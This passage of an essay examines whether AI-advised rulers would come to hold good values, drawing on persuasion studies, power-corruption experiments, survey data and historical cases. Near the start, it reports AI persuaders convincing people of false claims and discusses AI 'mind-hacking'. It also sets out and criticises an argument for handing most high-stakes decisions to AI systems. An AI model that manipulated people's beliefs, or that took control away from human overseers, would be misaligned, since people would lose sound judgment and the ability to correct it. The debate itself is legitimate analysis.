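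When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. A ruler might talk to his advisor every day for centuries, and nobody knows whether the small remaining effects would add up. He might also hold his nationalism much more firmly than most people hold their views on British policy. These results suggest that an advisor who could change his mind could lead him to a false conclusion about as easily as to a true one.

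### Insight or manipulation

Suppose the nationalist talks to his advisor for a year and comes to care about the minority. He may have understood something about them, or the AI may have manipulated him, which Carlsmith calls "mind-hacking". If there are no moral truths to check his new values against, it is hard to tell which happened.

He considers judging a method of persuasion by whether it would have worked for any message. If a speaker could convince you of anything, you have a reason to distrust that speaker. The AI persuaders look suspicious by this test, since their false claims persuaded people about as well as their true ones. But people's attachment to whichever town they grew up in would look suspicious too, and few would call that brainwashing.

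Other influences work through their content but are still hard to classify. Carlsmith imagines a novel that turns altruists into egoists without lies or errors of logic. An altruist who hears about the novel may think it brainwashes people, but after reading it he would think it had shown him a better way to live. Carlsmith leaves open whether either description is true. A moral realist can answer that the novel gives insight only if egoism is correct, but the altruist could not use that answer without already knowing whether egoism is correct.

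The ruler could at least find out how much depends on his choice of advisor. Suppose a hundred rulers with very different values each try the same course of reflection with two equally skilled advisors from different developers. Ninety become libertarian utilitarians with the first advisor, and ninety become Confucians with the second. The values most rulers ended up with therefore depended on which developer made the advisor. Someone who saw only the first result would wrongly conclude that reflection itself leads most people to libertarian utilitarianism.

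Even a candid AI advisor can't mention everything, and what it chooses to mention first could influence which values a ruler adopts. An AI that kept pointing out contradictions in what the ruler says would push him towards a tidy moral theory, but it could just as truthfully tell him that a religion would make him happier. The reader of the 2026 debate who thought a ruler might be just as content with Confucianism expects something like this.

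In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber hopes that different advisors could share reliable methods for finding the truth, so that people could trust one another's advice. He insists that developers must not decide the answers in advance, but worries that developers' biases will influence the advisors anyway, and that advisors will give people convincing arguments for what they already believe. Shared methods would help most with factual questions. If every advisor used the same method for moral questions, their agreement would be weaker evidence that the method was sound.

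Some developers have published the values they want their models to follow. In a passage that Bentham's Bulldog quotes, Anthropic hopes that its model, Claude, will follow the true universal ethics if there is one. If there isn't, Claude should follow whatever consensus would emerge as humanity's moral traditions grew in ways that people endorsed. If there is no such consensus, it should follow the ideals in Anthropic's own document, as people committed to those ideals would refine them. This passage covers Claude's own ethics, not how hard Claude should press a user who has different values. In the last case, the starting point would be the developer's ideals, which a ruler who controlled the model could replace with his own.

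### Handing the decisions to AI

Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should eventually let AI systems that reflect carefully on morality, and change their values when they find good reasons to, make most high-stakes decisions. Such systems could be more virtuous than people because developers can aim for virtue, which evolution did not do. They could also be far more intelligent, and fast enough to deal with dangers that leave no time for human debate. The proposal is meant for a whole society, which might carry it out by giving AI systems political rights, but a ruling group could put it into effect by order.

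A ruler willing to hand over the decisions once would avoid both of the problems that advice can't fix, because he would no longer need to care about each answer or follow each argument.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog doesn't think it would be enough for humans to stay in charge and take advice from AI. Letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would not improve them. People have also tended to correct the moral errors they least minded correcting, so they would often most want to reject the AI's most important advice. The blogger guesses that a good handoff of control to AI would lead to the best world if there are moral truths, and otherwise to a compromise among reasonable values. The compromise might have less than a tenth of the best world's value, and a future run by humans might have less than a tenth of the compromise's. These guesses depend on the assumption that a future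 loses most of its value unless someone deliberately aims at the good.

The chess comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess. Philosophers still disagree about questions such as whether adding happy people makes the world better, so there are no agreed answers to check an AI's work against. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI systems have become better at philosophy than the best humans. But an AI that was merely very persuasive might do well in such a survey too.

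Bentham's Bulldog wants developers to make sure the AI is aligned before anyone hands over power, but also expects the moral truth to look alien to us. One reader asked why an AI that shared human values would adopt a morality so different from them. If it did, its developers might struggle to tell a moral discovery from a malfunction. Conitzer thinks people could feel more comfortable leaving decisions to a superintelligence if moral realism were true, because there would then be moral truths for it to discover. But he also asks whether we would accept the answer if it were to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with lizards.

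The objection that a handoff takes power away from humans has much less force under a ruling group, since nearly everyone has already lost that power. The rulers would have more to lose, but Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and the AI decides what happens in the rest of the universe. A ruler who cared mostly about his own nation might readily accept this, but the protesters in the port city would still live under his rule.

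It also matters whether the rulers could reverse a handoff to AI. Bentham's Bulldog would like an early handoff to be reversible through some legal process, and suggests that governments could require AI systems from several companies to agree on a plan first. Under a ruling group, there would be no independent court to run that process and perhaps no independent companies. As another reader objected, whoever can rewrite an AI's values still controls what it decides. If the five rulers kept that ability, they could use it the first time the AI released a protester they wanted in prison, but if they gave it up, nobody could correct an AI whose values turned out to be wrong.

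## What power does to the people who hold it

A ruler who can rewrite his AI advisor hears only what he is willing to hear, so his character matters however good the advice could be. People who win power may be worse than average before they get it (a *selection effect*), and holding power may also change them (a *treatment effect*). A survey that found more cruelty among dictators than among other people would not show which effect was responsible. The difference matters because choosing rulers by lottery would avoid most cruel rulers if the cause was selection, but would not help if power itself made people cruel.

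### Who gets power

Davidson expects selection to be strong. He thinks people willing to take over the world are more likely than others to have *dark triad* traits, which are narcissism (roughly, self-importance), Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy (a lack of empathy or remorse). He also argues that whether people seize power depends more on how far they respect the law and others' freedom than on their long-term goals. Selection would therefore exclude scrupulous people whatever future they wanted, but could include an idealist who thought the end justified the means.

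The optimist in the 2026 debate agrees that malevolent people are overrepresented in positions of power, but he guesses that fewer than 1% of humans are sadistic towards most others. Suppose the figure is 1%. If sadists are ten times as likely as other people to become rulers, about 9% of rulers will be sadists. A group of five rulers would then have a 38% chance of including at least one sadist, if the members' characters were independent. If sadists are a hundred times as likely to become rulers, about half of all rulers will be sadists.

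Nobody knows which multiple is right. The optimist thinks the powerful are only modestly worse than average, since they usually care for their children and pets, and people often gain power because others find them trustworthy and cooperative. But someone can love their children and pets and feel nothing for strangers, and someone who seized power with obedient AI systems would need far fewer people to trust them. Selection would probably be weaker if the ruler happened to be running the right government or company when AI became capable enough.

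Davidson counters that a secure ruler has less to gain by behaving badly. This is most convincing for Machiavellianism, since a ruler whom everyone must obey has little reason to scheme. But a narcissist wants admiration for its own sake, and he may want more of it once he rules the world. Security would not give a psychopath empathy, although he might leave people alone if hurting them brought him nothing.

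### Giving people power at random

Experiments can isolate the effect of power itself, because researchers assign it at random. The best-known ones only made people feel powerful for a few minutes, for example by asking them to recall a time when they had controlled someone else. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Galinsky, Magee and colleagues asked participants to draw the letter E on their own foreheads. Those who felt powerful were more likely to draw it from their own point of view, so that it looked backwards to anyone facing them. In two further experiments, participants who felt powerful were worse at allowing for other people not knowing what they knew.

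These results have not held up well. Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated one of the experiments about knowledge with 2,969 people. The original experiment found a large difference between powerful and powerless participants, 0.77 standard deviations. In the repeat, the difference was 0.03, with a margin of error that included zero, and only about one in twenty of the separate samples showed a significant effect. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as a failed replication.

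The forehead experiment has not replicated well either. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated it in person and ran versions online with American and British participants. Only the American sample's results leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 would mean no effect, with a confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.33. A brief feeling of power therefore probably has little effect on how well people see other points of view, though decades of real power could still have a large one.

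Experiments with real money have produced stronger evidence. For *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Leaders set their own pay and that of either one or three anonymous followers, who were in the same room and had no say. With one follower, the default was 220 points for the leader and 190 for the follower. The leader could instead give up 10 points to give the follower 20 more, or gain 50 by taking 60 from the follower. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points and cost their followers 180 in total.

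The researchers treated having more followers or more options as having more power. Either one made leaders more likely to enrich themselves at their followers' expense:

| Estimated chance of a selfish choice | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

Some of this may have a more innocent explanation. When a leader with three followers took the extra 50 points, each follower lost only a third of what a single follower would have lost, so the choice may have seemed less harmful. The fourth option also offered three times the gain. But a ruler can also spread small losses over billions of people, and has far more to choose from.

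A second study tested whether leaders would break rules they had endorsed. Participants first said which option a responsible leader should choose, and only about 3% picked the selfish one. The researchers announced this result to everyone, then had 168 leaders make fifteen decisions each. After five decisions, 72 of the leaders got two more followers, and after ten they also got the fourth option. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 47% of those whose power stayed the same avoided it throughout the last ten decisions, compared with 19% of those whose power grew. Power had the strongest effect on leaders with high testosterone.

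In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment to study *moral identity*, which is how central being a moral person is to someone's sense of who they are. When people felt powerful, those with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly, and those with a strong one acted less selfishly.

Bendahan and colleagues expected honesty, which they measured with a personality questionnaire, to protect leaders in a similar way. More honest leaders made fewer selfish choices at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of gaining power. Honesty and moral identity are different traits, so this isn't a failed replication. Still, the result makes it doubtful that we could solve the problem just by choosing principled rulers.

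Power may also affect how people reason about morality. In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) varied the same two kinds of power, the number of followers and the number of options. Leaders with more followers relied less on moral principles in their reasoning. For a ruling group this could be worse than ordinary greed, because its members would need that reasoning to examine their own values. The experiment compared one follower with three, so it is weak evidence about people with power over billions.

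Alternatively, power may mostly free people to act on traits they already have. *Interpersonal Power*, a review by Sturm and Antonakis, notes that power often makes people feel entitled, but that its effects are not always bad and may depend on the individual. If so, who gets power matters more than how power changes them. But power may also change the traits themselves. Mead and colleagues (2018) suggest that power may corrupt people by making them more narcissistic, especially those with high testosterone. Finding many narcissists among leaders would then be weak evidence that narcissists are better at winning power, because some leaders could have become narcissists after gaining it.

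### Whether secure power would improve people

The optimist accepts that power has usually come with corruption, but he blames the struggle to win and keep it, and he claims that secure power "purifies". Many monarchs knew that losing power could mean torture or death for themselves and their families. He thinks most people's conduct depends on their circumstances, and that character changes much more over a lifetime than we tend to assume, so he expects a ruler with nothing to fear to behave better and, over decades, to become a better person.

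The optimist expects honest criticism to help. The ruler will hear people call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and the optimist thinks he will almost certainly ask his AI whether they have a point. A person who is safe can consider the answer calmly, without having to defend himself as a threatened person would. This is plausible for a ruler who wants to know whether his critics are right, but one who has always found criticism unbearable could use his security to avoid it.

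The optimist puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 1% to 10% and the chance of a good or very good one at 90% to 99%, which leaves almost no probability for a dull or mildly bad future. He thinks a lasting future of that kind is unlikely because he can't picture a ruler filling the universe with suburbs and never changing his mind. He also counts a future locked into traditional values as fairly good if everyone in it is happy, so his estimate for good outcomes includes decent futures that fall well short of near-best.

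The word "purify" is also unclear. Sometimes the optimist means that rulers will become kinder, and sometimes that their values will become more coherent. A mostly kind ruler could benefit from both. But a ruler who mainly wanted others to suffer would become more consistently cruel as his values became more coherent. The optimist agrees, and thinks no amount of safety or happiness would improve the worst people.

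His theory that competition makes people worse also implies that a ruler will be near his worst on the day he wins, just after the hardest competition of his life. If the struggle has left him 20 points below average on some scale of kindness, and security restores one point each decade, he will need two centuries just to become average. The optimist warns that the transition could be rough, but he expects later reflection to matter more than the values the ruler starts with. This is true only if the ruler hasn't already done something irreversible by then.

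Several readers of the debate doubted that safety would improve anyone. The reader who imagined a child with every wish granted thinks comfort makes people complacent, because they face the hardships that improve them more often by necessity or accident than by choice. The comparison is a little unfair, because an adult ruler has already spent decades being refused things and learning to live with others. But he could stop learning once nobody refused him anything. The optimist replied that a little goodwill is enough. If so, his case depends on how good people already are, and power doesn't need to improve them.

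Another reader pointed out that many people are physically safe and still worry about what others think of them. A dictator with the same worry might control what his subjects read and say so that they kept a high opinion of him. The optimist answered that this fear is much milder than fearing that your family will be tortured, and that the easiest way for a ruler to be popular is to give people what they want. He conceded that a ruler could instead have his AI make everyone admire him, and that being horrible does win status with some people. The members of a ruling group would also have one another to impress, and with their wealth and safety secure, they might compete over whose subjects were the most devoted.

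A ruler who thinks he is good could cause a different problem. One reader imagined a world where good people rule and torture no one, but use "incentives" that make life hell for bad people who don't improve. The optimist suggested using pleasant incentives instead, then wondered whether anyone should be designing ways to change people at all. A happy and confident ruler might never ask that question.

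Removing fear would also remove the kind of restraint that fear produced among Stalin's successors. The optimist's opponent thinks a ruler who faced no resistance would gradually come to see other people as less important, or even less real.

### Separating fear from power

These explanations make different predictions about what happens when a ruler becomes safer or more powerful:

| Explanation | More security, same power | More power, same security |
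|---|---|---|
| Fear corrupts | Rulers treat people better | Little change |
| Power corrupts | Little change | Rulers treat people worse |
| Power reveals character | Kind rulers become kinder in practice, cruel ones crueller | Kind rulers become kinder in practice, cruel ones crueller |

They are hard to test on real power-holders, because security usually comes with other changes. For example, a judge appointed for life has less to fear than one who faces an election, but also less reason to please anybody.

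The Swiss experiments come closest to testing the fear explanation. The leaders were anonymous, their followers couldn't punish them, and no rival could replace them. More power still made them more selfish, so power can corrupt people who have nothing to fear. The optimist could fairly answer that the students still wanted more money, whereas a ruler who owned everything would hardly notice a little more. The experiments also lasted only minutes or hours, and his claim is about decades.

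The optimist's opponent points out that King Leopold II was good to Belgians while he was horrible to the Congolese, over whom he had far more power. Selection can't explain this difference, because the same man ruled both. The optimist blames greed instead, since Leopold wanted the Congo's rubber. The opponent replies that the early United States treated Native Americans terribly even though it didn't need their labour. The optimist answers that it wanted their land. An AI-assisted ruler might want neither labour nor land from his subjects, so neither example settles how he would treat them.

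The optimist says that in the last decades of Russian serfdom, nobles committed some of their worst abuses when they faced financial ruin and tried to extract more from their serfs. If that is right, less secure masters treated people worse than more secure ones did. But he says everything he knows about the period came from asking AI models. Even a well-documented pattern would not show that fear caused the abuses, because nobles facing ruin were also short of money.

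Lammers, Stoker and Stapel (2009) distinguished *social power*, influence over other people, from *personal power*, freedom from other people's influence. A secure ruler would have an extreme amount of both. In their experiment with 113 people, social power reduced stereotyping and personal power increased it. *Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal Power”* repeated the experiment with 295 people. Those with social power again stereotyped less than those with personal power, but the effects were considerably smaller, and neither group differed significantly from a control group. The replication gives no evidence that independence by itself makes people fairer to others.

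A better test would vary power and security separately. Researchers could give leaders either one follower or three, and tell half of them that after each round they had a one-in-five chance of being replaced by a computer, whatever they did. The threat would make those leaders insecure without making them answerable to anyone. If the secure leaders took less from their followers, that would be some direct evidence for the optimist's view. The researchers could also pay some leaders so much beforehand that a few extra points hardly mattered, which would show whether abundance produces the effect he attributes to security.

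Even that experiment could test only how people behave, not whether good behaviour slowly turns into good character. Studying that would require people who had held power safely for most of their lives. Hereditary monarchs held power for long enough, but many had to fear their own relatives.

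## How values have changed in societies and individuals

There is plenty of evidence about how people's values change, but few people have held secure power long enough to show how it changes theirs. Surveys have followed societies for about forty years, and historians can trace some moral changes over centuries. Researchers have also studied people who set time aside to think about a moral or political question. This evidence is relevant to a ruling group only if the causes of these changes would also affect the rulers.

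### Forty years of surveys

Researchers for the World Values Survey have asked people around the world many of the same questions since 1981. Its *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) compares societies on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, depending on how much religious doctrine matters in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression, depending on how free people are to plan their lives without regard to family obligations. As people become richer and better educated, live longer and have fewer children, their descendants tend to become more secular and self-expressive. The World Values Survey concludes that humanity is in the middle of an "emancipatory moral progression".

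Between 1981 and 2022, the values of different countries moved further apart. The evidence comes from 40 questions asked in all seven rounds of the survey and from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part more than once. For 27 of the 40 questions, the spread of countries' average answers tended to grow. Between the first round and the last, it rose by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% for euthanasia and by 42% for whether children should learn obedience. The distance between each country's answers and the global median also grew, and it was largest for rich countries, especially in the West.

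Two pairs of places show how values can become more liberal overall and still diverge:

| Question | Place | Earlier survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? (0 = never, 1 = always) | Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| | Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Is obedience an important quality in a child? (share agreeing) | Australia | 39% | 18% |
| | Pakistan | 32% | 49% |

Canada and Hong Kong both became more tolerant between about 2000 and 2020, but Canada changed faster, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. Canada remained the more tolerant of the two, which fits the World Values Survey's observation that countries' relative positions have stayed remarkably stable. Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions, but neighbouring countries became more alike, and the worldwide divergence slowed in the later survey rounds.

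Average income roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong over those twenty years, from about $25,000 to $50,000. The gap between their values still grew by half, which should not have happened if wealth led everyone to the same values. Hong Kong also passed from British to Chinese rule in 1997, so wealth was not the only influence. Still, wealth and security would not necessarily lead five rulers from different cultures to agree.

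The survey also questions different people each time, so a country's values can change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 20% of older people and 60% of younger people think divorce is acceptable. Once younger people have replaced half of the older ones, 40% of the population thinks so, even if nobody has changed their opinion. Some of the trend towards secular values probably happened this way, through the descendants the World Values Survey mentions. Rulers who don't age would not be replaced by descendants with different values, so the group's values could change only if the rulers changed their own minds.

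### What ended slavery

Slavery was legal in most of the world for most of recorded history, but governments have outlawed it almost everywhere. Argument, economic interest, foreign pressure and resistance by enslaved people helped end it, and historians disagree about how much each mattered.

In 1776 the Quakers of Philadelphia, some of whom had owned slaves, decided to expel members who refused to free theirs. In 1792 nearly 400,000 people in Britain signed petitions against the slave trade, and Parliament banned it in 1807. Most signers had nothing to gain from the ban, so moral argument must have persuaded many of them.

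The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery because its Caribbean sugar colonies were in economic decline. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it. Money certainly affected how slavery ended. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, it promised the owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

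Many other countries gave up slave trading or slavery under pressure from Britain, as Forethought points out. Brazil, for example, banned the import of slaves in 1831 but hardly enforced the ban. In 1850 British warships began seizing slave ships in Brazilian waters and ports, and Brazil passed a new law that it did enforce.

The case against slavery was equally good in the French colonies of Saint-Domingue and Guadeloupe, but freedom lasted only in Saint-Domingue, where former slaves could defend it by force. Enslaved people there began a revolt in 1791 that France could not put down. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, partly to win the rebels over as allies, but Napoleon reversed this policy in 1802. His army restored slavery in Guadeloupe, where it lasted until 1848. In Saint-Domingue the former slaves defeated his army and founded Haiti.

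A ruling group would not have to worry about foreign warships or revolts. If machines did all the work, it would have no economic reason to keep slaves or to free them. A ruler who enjoyed having human servants who couldn't leave could keep them at almost no cost, and would free them only if argument or sympathy moved him.

The abolition of slavery gives limited evidence that a small ruling group would converge on good values. Moral argument worked best on people who didn't own slaves, and they then put pressure on the people who did. Most planters in Jamaica and the American South never changed their minds, and had to be outvoted, paid or defeated. A ruler would be in the planter's position. Some planters did change, such as Robert Carter, one of the richest in Virginia, who underwent a religious conversion and in 1791 began to free more than 450 people whom the law allowed him to keep.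 But abolition would have taken a very long time if it had depended on every planter doing the same.

Enslaved people also changed minds by describing what had happened to them. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published an autobiography in 1789 that sold widely in Britain. A candid AI advisor could bring rulers thousands of such accounts. Testimony is probably the part of victims' influence that would survive best under a small ruling group, although the rulers could refuse to listen.

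### Why past progress may not continue

Forethought accepts that prevailing views on slavery, democracy and the treatment of women have improved, but it thinks this is only weak evidence that most people will reach the right values. People tend to see history as leading up to their own values. They also hear less about what has got worse, because calling a change a moral decline often means defending a view that is now taboo.

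Forethought judges the record by total utilitarianism to show how different it can look. If the American birth rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the United States would now have more than a billion people, and on this view the missing lives are an enormous loss. Factory farms didn't exist in 1900, and by 2025 they were killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. Many people will be unmoved by the smaller population, but anyone who thinks animal suffering matters has to count factory farming as a very large step backwards.

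Chance may also have played a large part. If Germany had won the Second World War, or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, modern values might be much more authoritarian. Historians in that world might also have written about centuries of moral progress.

Even if the progress was real and had a reliable cause, the same cause might not solve the problems that remain. Many groups won their rights by protesting. Animals and people who don't exist yet can't protest, even though a ruler who settles other galaxies will decide how many of those people ever exist.

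Forethought considers one way values could improve without anyone changing their mind. People who care about future generations may save more than people who want to enjoy their money now, and may choose to have more children. Over time, people with this concern would then make up more of the world's population and hold more of its wealth. Forethought doubts that this would be enough, because a patient person can also be selfish or follow a misguided ideology. The process could hardly start under a ruling group that already owned everything, because nobody else could gradually build up a larger share of the wealth.

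The remaining hope is that the rulers would improve their values by thinking about them. Concern for animals is a useful test of whether thinking can do this, because animals can't pressure anyone and people have to give something up to help them.

### How far reflection changes beliefs

Nobody has studied people who reflected for centuries. The experiments lasted hours or days, and even a philosopher's career lasts only a few decades.

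In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend at a hotel in Dallas, discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The event, called America in One Room, was a *deliberative poll*, which tries to find out what a representative group of people would think if they had time to consider an issue properly. The participants read arguments for and against 47 proposals, talked in groups of about 13 with a neutral moderator, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*). They rated each proposal in a confidential questionnaire before and after the discussions. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending.

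Many participants changed their minds. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Democratic support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62% to 21%, partly because participants worried about the cost of such programmes. The control group's views hardly changed.

Most of these changes didn't last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up survey of both groups ten months later. Participants had largely gone back to their earlier views on the most divisive proposals, and the remaining changes disappeared when compared with the control group. The participants had gone home to their usual friends and news sources during a bitter election campaign. A ruler who spent a weekend reflecting would also go back to his usual companions, though he could repeat the weekend as often as he liked.

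*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) describes a shorter experiment, which tested the effect of a philosophy class. The researchers divided 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article arguing that it is wrong to eat meat, could watch a related video, and discussed the argument in class for 50 minutes. The other did the same with an article about giving to charity. About a week later, 43% of the students in the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of those in the charity group.

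The class clearly changed some students' beliefs, but it's hard to say whether the argument caused the change. All the teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were vegetarians, and agreement ranged from 27% among one assistant's students to 59% among another's. Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that he suspected social influence had the greatest effect and rational argument the least, while his two co-authors thought reason might have played a bigger part. If Schwitzgebel is right, rulers' beliefs could depend more on whom they spend time with than on which arguments they hear.

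### Whether it brings people together

Deliberation brought Republicans and Democrats closer together. Of the 47 proposals in Dallas, 26 had divided the parties sharply at the start. The parties' average ratings moved closer on 22 of those, and Fishkin and colleagues counted 19 of these shifts as significant. On refugees, for example, the gap shrank from 3.75 points to 2.33 on a 0-to-10 scale. Members of each party also felt 13 or 14 points warmer towards the other on a 100-point scale. A later event on voting rules and other democratic reforms had similar results, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues*.

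However, the parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had divided them less sharply. Fishkin and colleagues think the most polarised participants had mainly heard one side of the argument, so they had a lot to learn from the other. This would explain both results, and it suggests that the benefit shrinks once people have heard both sides. Five rulers with good AI advisors could quickly hear both sides and still have most of their disagreements.

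The philosophy class changed students' average view but did not bring their views closer together. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average answer about factory-farmed meat was 0.58 points higher among students who had studied it than among those who had not. The spread of answers was about the same in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1.65 among those who had studied it and 1.69 among the others.

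Professional philosophers have spent far longer on these questions, and they still disagree about most of the basic ones. The 2020 PhilPapers survey, by David Bourget and David Chalmers, covered about 1,800 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries. About 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. When asked about the main theories of right action, some chose more than one. Deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, was favoured by 32%, consequentialism, which judges them by results, by 31%, and virtue ethics, which starts from good character, by 37%.

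They agreed more about some practical questions. About 75% thought capital punishment was impermissible, and 82% thought first-trimester abortion was permissible. But 48% favoured eating meat, while 27% favoured vegetarianism and 18% veganism. About 77% said they would not enter a machine that gave them a lifetime of pleasant but unreal experiences, and 13% said they would.

This pattern fits the view that people who reflect can agree about many things that matter for a decent future and still want different near-best futures. Reflection may not have produced the agreement, however, because most academics in these countries are politically liberal and might oppose capital punishment anyway. The disagreement is more informative, because these philosophers read many of the same books and know one another's arguments, yet decades of study have not led them to the same theory. But philosophers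 build careers by disagreeing, so rulers without that incentive might agree more easily.

### Whether it changes conduct

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) could find little evidence on whether ethics classes change how students behave. There were only two laboratory studies of honesty and two sets of data on donations to student charities, which together suggested no overall effect. Before studying a class on the ethics of eating meat, he expected no effect there either, while his co-authors on that study predicted that students would buy less meat.

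His co-authors were right. The researchers obtained records of 13,642 purchases by 495 of the students at campus restaurants. Before the class, 52% of purchases costing at least $4.99 contained meat. Afterwards, the figure was 45% for students who had studied meat ethics and still 52% for the others. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* reports that meat-eating showed no sign of rising again in the two months of data. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer's *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* studied 730 students in three more classes, half of whom also watched a video with footage of factory farms, and again found that students ate less meat.

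Other parts of the first experiment were less encouraging. Students also received $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant with attractive vegan dishes, but only a third used them, and just 10% of those in each group chose something vegetarian or vegan. The students who had read about charity, and so had read that it was wrong to spend money on luxuries when it could save a life, were slightly *less* likely than the others to say they planned to avoid expensive luxuries. They may have resented the argument or realised how much they would have to give up to follow it. A ruler may learn that he ought to give up most of a galaxy, which is a far greater sacrifice than skipping a burger.

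The weekend in Dallas seems to have affected participants' voting preferences. When asked a year later how they would vote, they favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. The difference was greatest among people with fairly moderate views. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made participants more interested in politics and more confident that their opinions were worth hearing. That could explain why their voting preferences differed from the control group's even though their views on policy had mostly gone back to where they started. Such a large effect from one weekend is surprising, and other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

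Ethics professors do not seem to behave better than other professors, which suggests that reflection does not reliably improve conduct. For a 2014 paper, Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 208 professors in other departments on eight issues, including voting, giving to charity and answering students' emails. The ethicists did not clearly behave better on any of them. About 60% of the ethicists thought it was morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the remaining professors, but the philosophers reported eating meat about as often as everyone else.

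Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on most issues, but this time they reported eating less meat. Neither survey shows how studying ethics affected anyone's behavior, because people choose to become ethicists. People who find it hard to be good might be especially drawn to ethics, and might have behaved worse without it.

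Schwitzgebel has suggested another explanation, that most people aim to be about as good as the people around them. An ethicist may then conclude that eating meat is wrong but keep eating it because his colleagues do. If people usually behave this way, the rulers would compare themselves with one another. A ruler who gave his subjects slightly more freedom than the other four gave theirs could feel that he had done enough.

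## Rulers who changed and rulers who hardened

The people in these surveys and classes had little power over anyone else. A few past rulers said they became better men while in power. Others began with generous plans and ended as tyrants. The records are incomplete and often flattering, but they are almost the only evidence about people who held great power for decades.

### What would count as conversion

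A king who stops persecuting a religious sect may have come to think persecution is wrong, or he may need the sect's soldiers for a war. He behaves the same way in both cases until the war is over. He has undergone a moral conversion, rather than a change of tactics, only if his ends have changed and he now cares about the sect's members for their own sake.

Historians can't observe what a dead king ultimately valued, but they can ask what he gave up when he changed and how long the change lasted. A king who gives up something he wanted and could have kept is more likely to be sincere. Tactical changes tend to reverse when circumstances change, so good conduct that continues for twenty years after the danger has passed is better evidence than a moving apology.

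A king is a good precedent for a ruling group if he changed because of an argument or because he saw people suffer, but not if he changed because he had lost a war, since nobody could defeat the five rulers.

### Ashoka after Kalinga

Ashoka ruled most of the Indian subcontinent from about 268 to 232 BCE. Eight years after his coronation he conquered Kalinga, a kingdom on the east coast, and he later had an account of the war, Rock Edict XIII, carved on rocks around his empire. According to History of Odisha's *the 13th major rock edict of asoka*, he recorded that 150,000 people were deported, 100,000 were killed and many times that number died. In the translation printed in Macmillan's *Governing an Indian Empire*, he declares "deep remorse for having conquered the Kalingas". He adds that he would now find even a hundredth or a thousandth of those deaths deplorable.

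Ashoka is the best case for the optimist because he changed after winning his war. No enemy forced him to apologise, and he could still have attacked the independent kingdoms in the far south. Historians know of no later war that he started. *Epigraphia Indica Vol 02* dates the steps of his change from his own statements, and he was still issuing religious edicts in the twenty-sixth year after his coronation, about eighteen years after the war.

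But he kept Kalinga, and the edict contains no offer to send the deported people home. He also warned the forest peoples in his territory that he could still punish them despite his repentance, so that they would give up their crimes and "escape execution" (in the translation on World History Commons). He never abolished the death penalty, though he later gave condemned prisoners three days to prepare for death. He told his descendants not to seek new conquests, but to be merciful if they did.

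He also left Edict XIII out of the inscriptions in Kalinga. He replaced it with two other edicts, and in one he wrote that he wanted for all men the happiness he wanted for his children. He may have been ashamed, or he may have thought it unwise to remind a conquered people of what he had done. EBSCO points out that he promised his subjects heavenly rewards for following his principles, which strengthened his authority.

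Nearly all the reliable evidence comes from Ashoka himself, who had every reason to present himself well. Later Buddhist writers portrayed him as a monster before his conversion, probably to make it more impressive. In one of their stories, he orders the killing of 18,000 members of a rival sect after converting, which historians also doubt. He probably came to value conquest less for its own sake and kept to this for the rest of his life, but he didn't come to think that he should give back what he had taken.

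### Emperor Wu and Akbar

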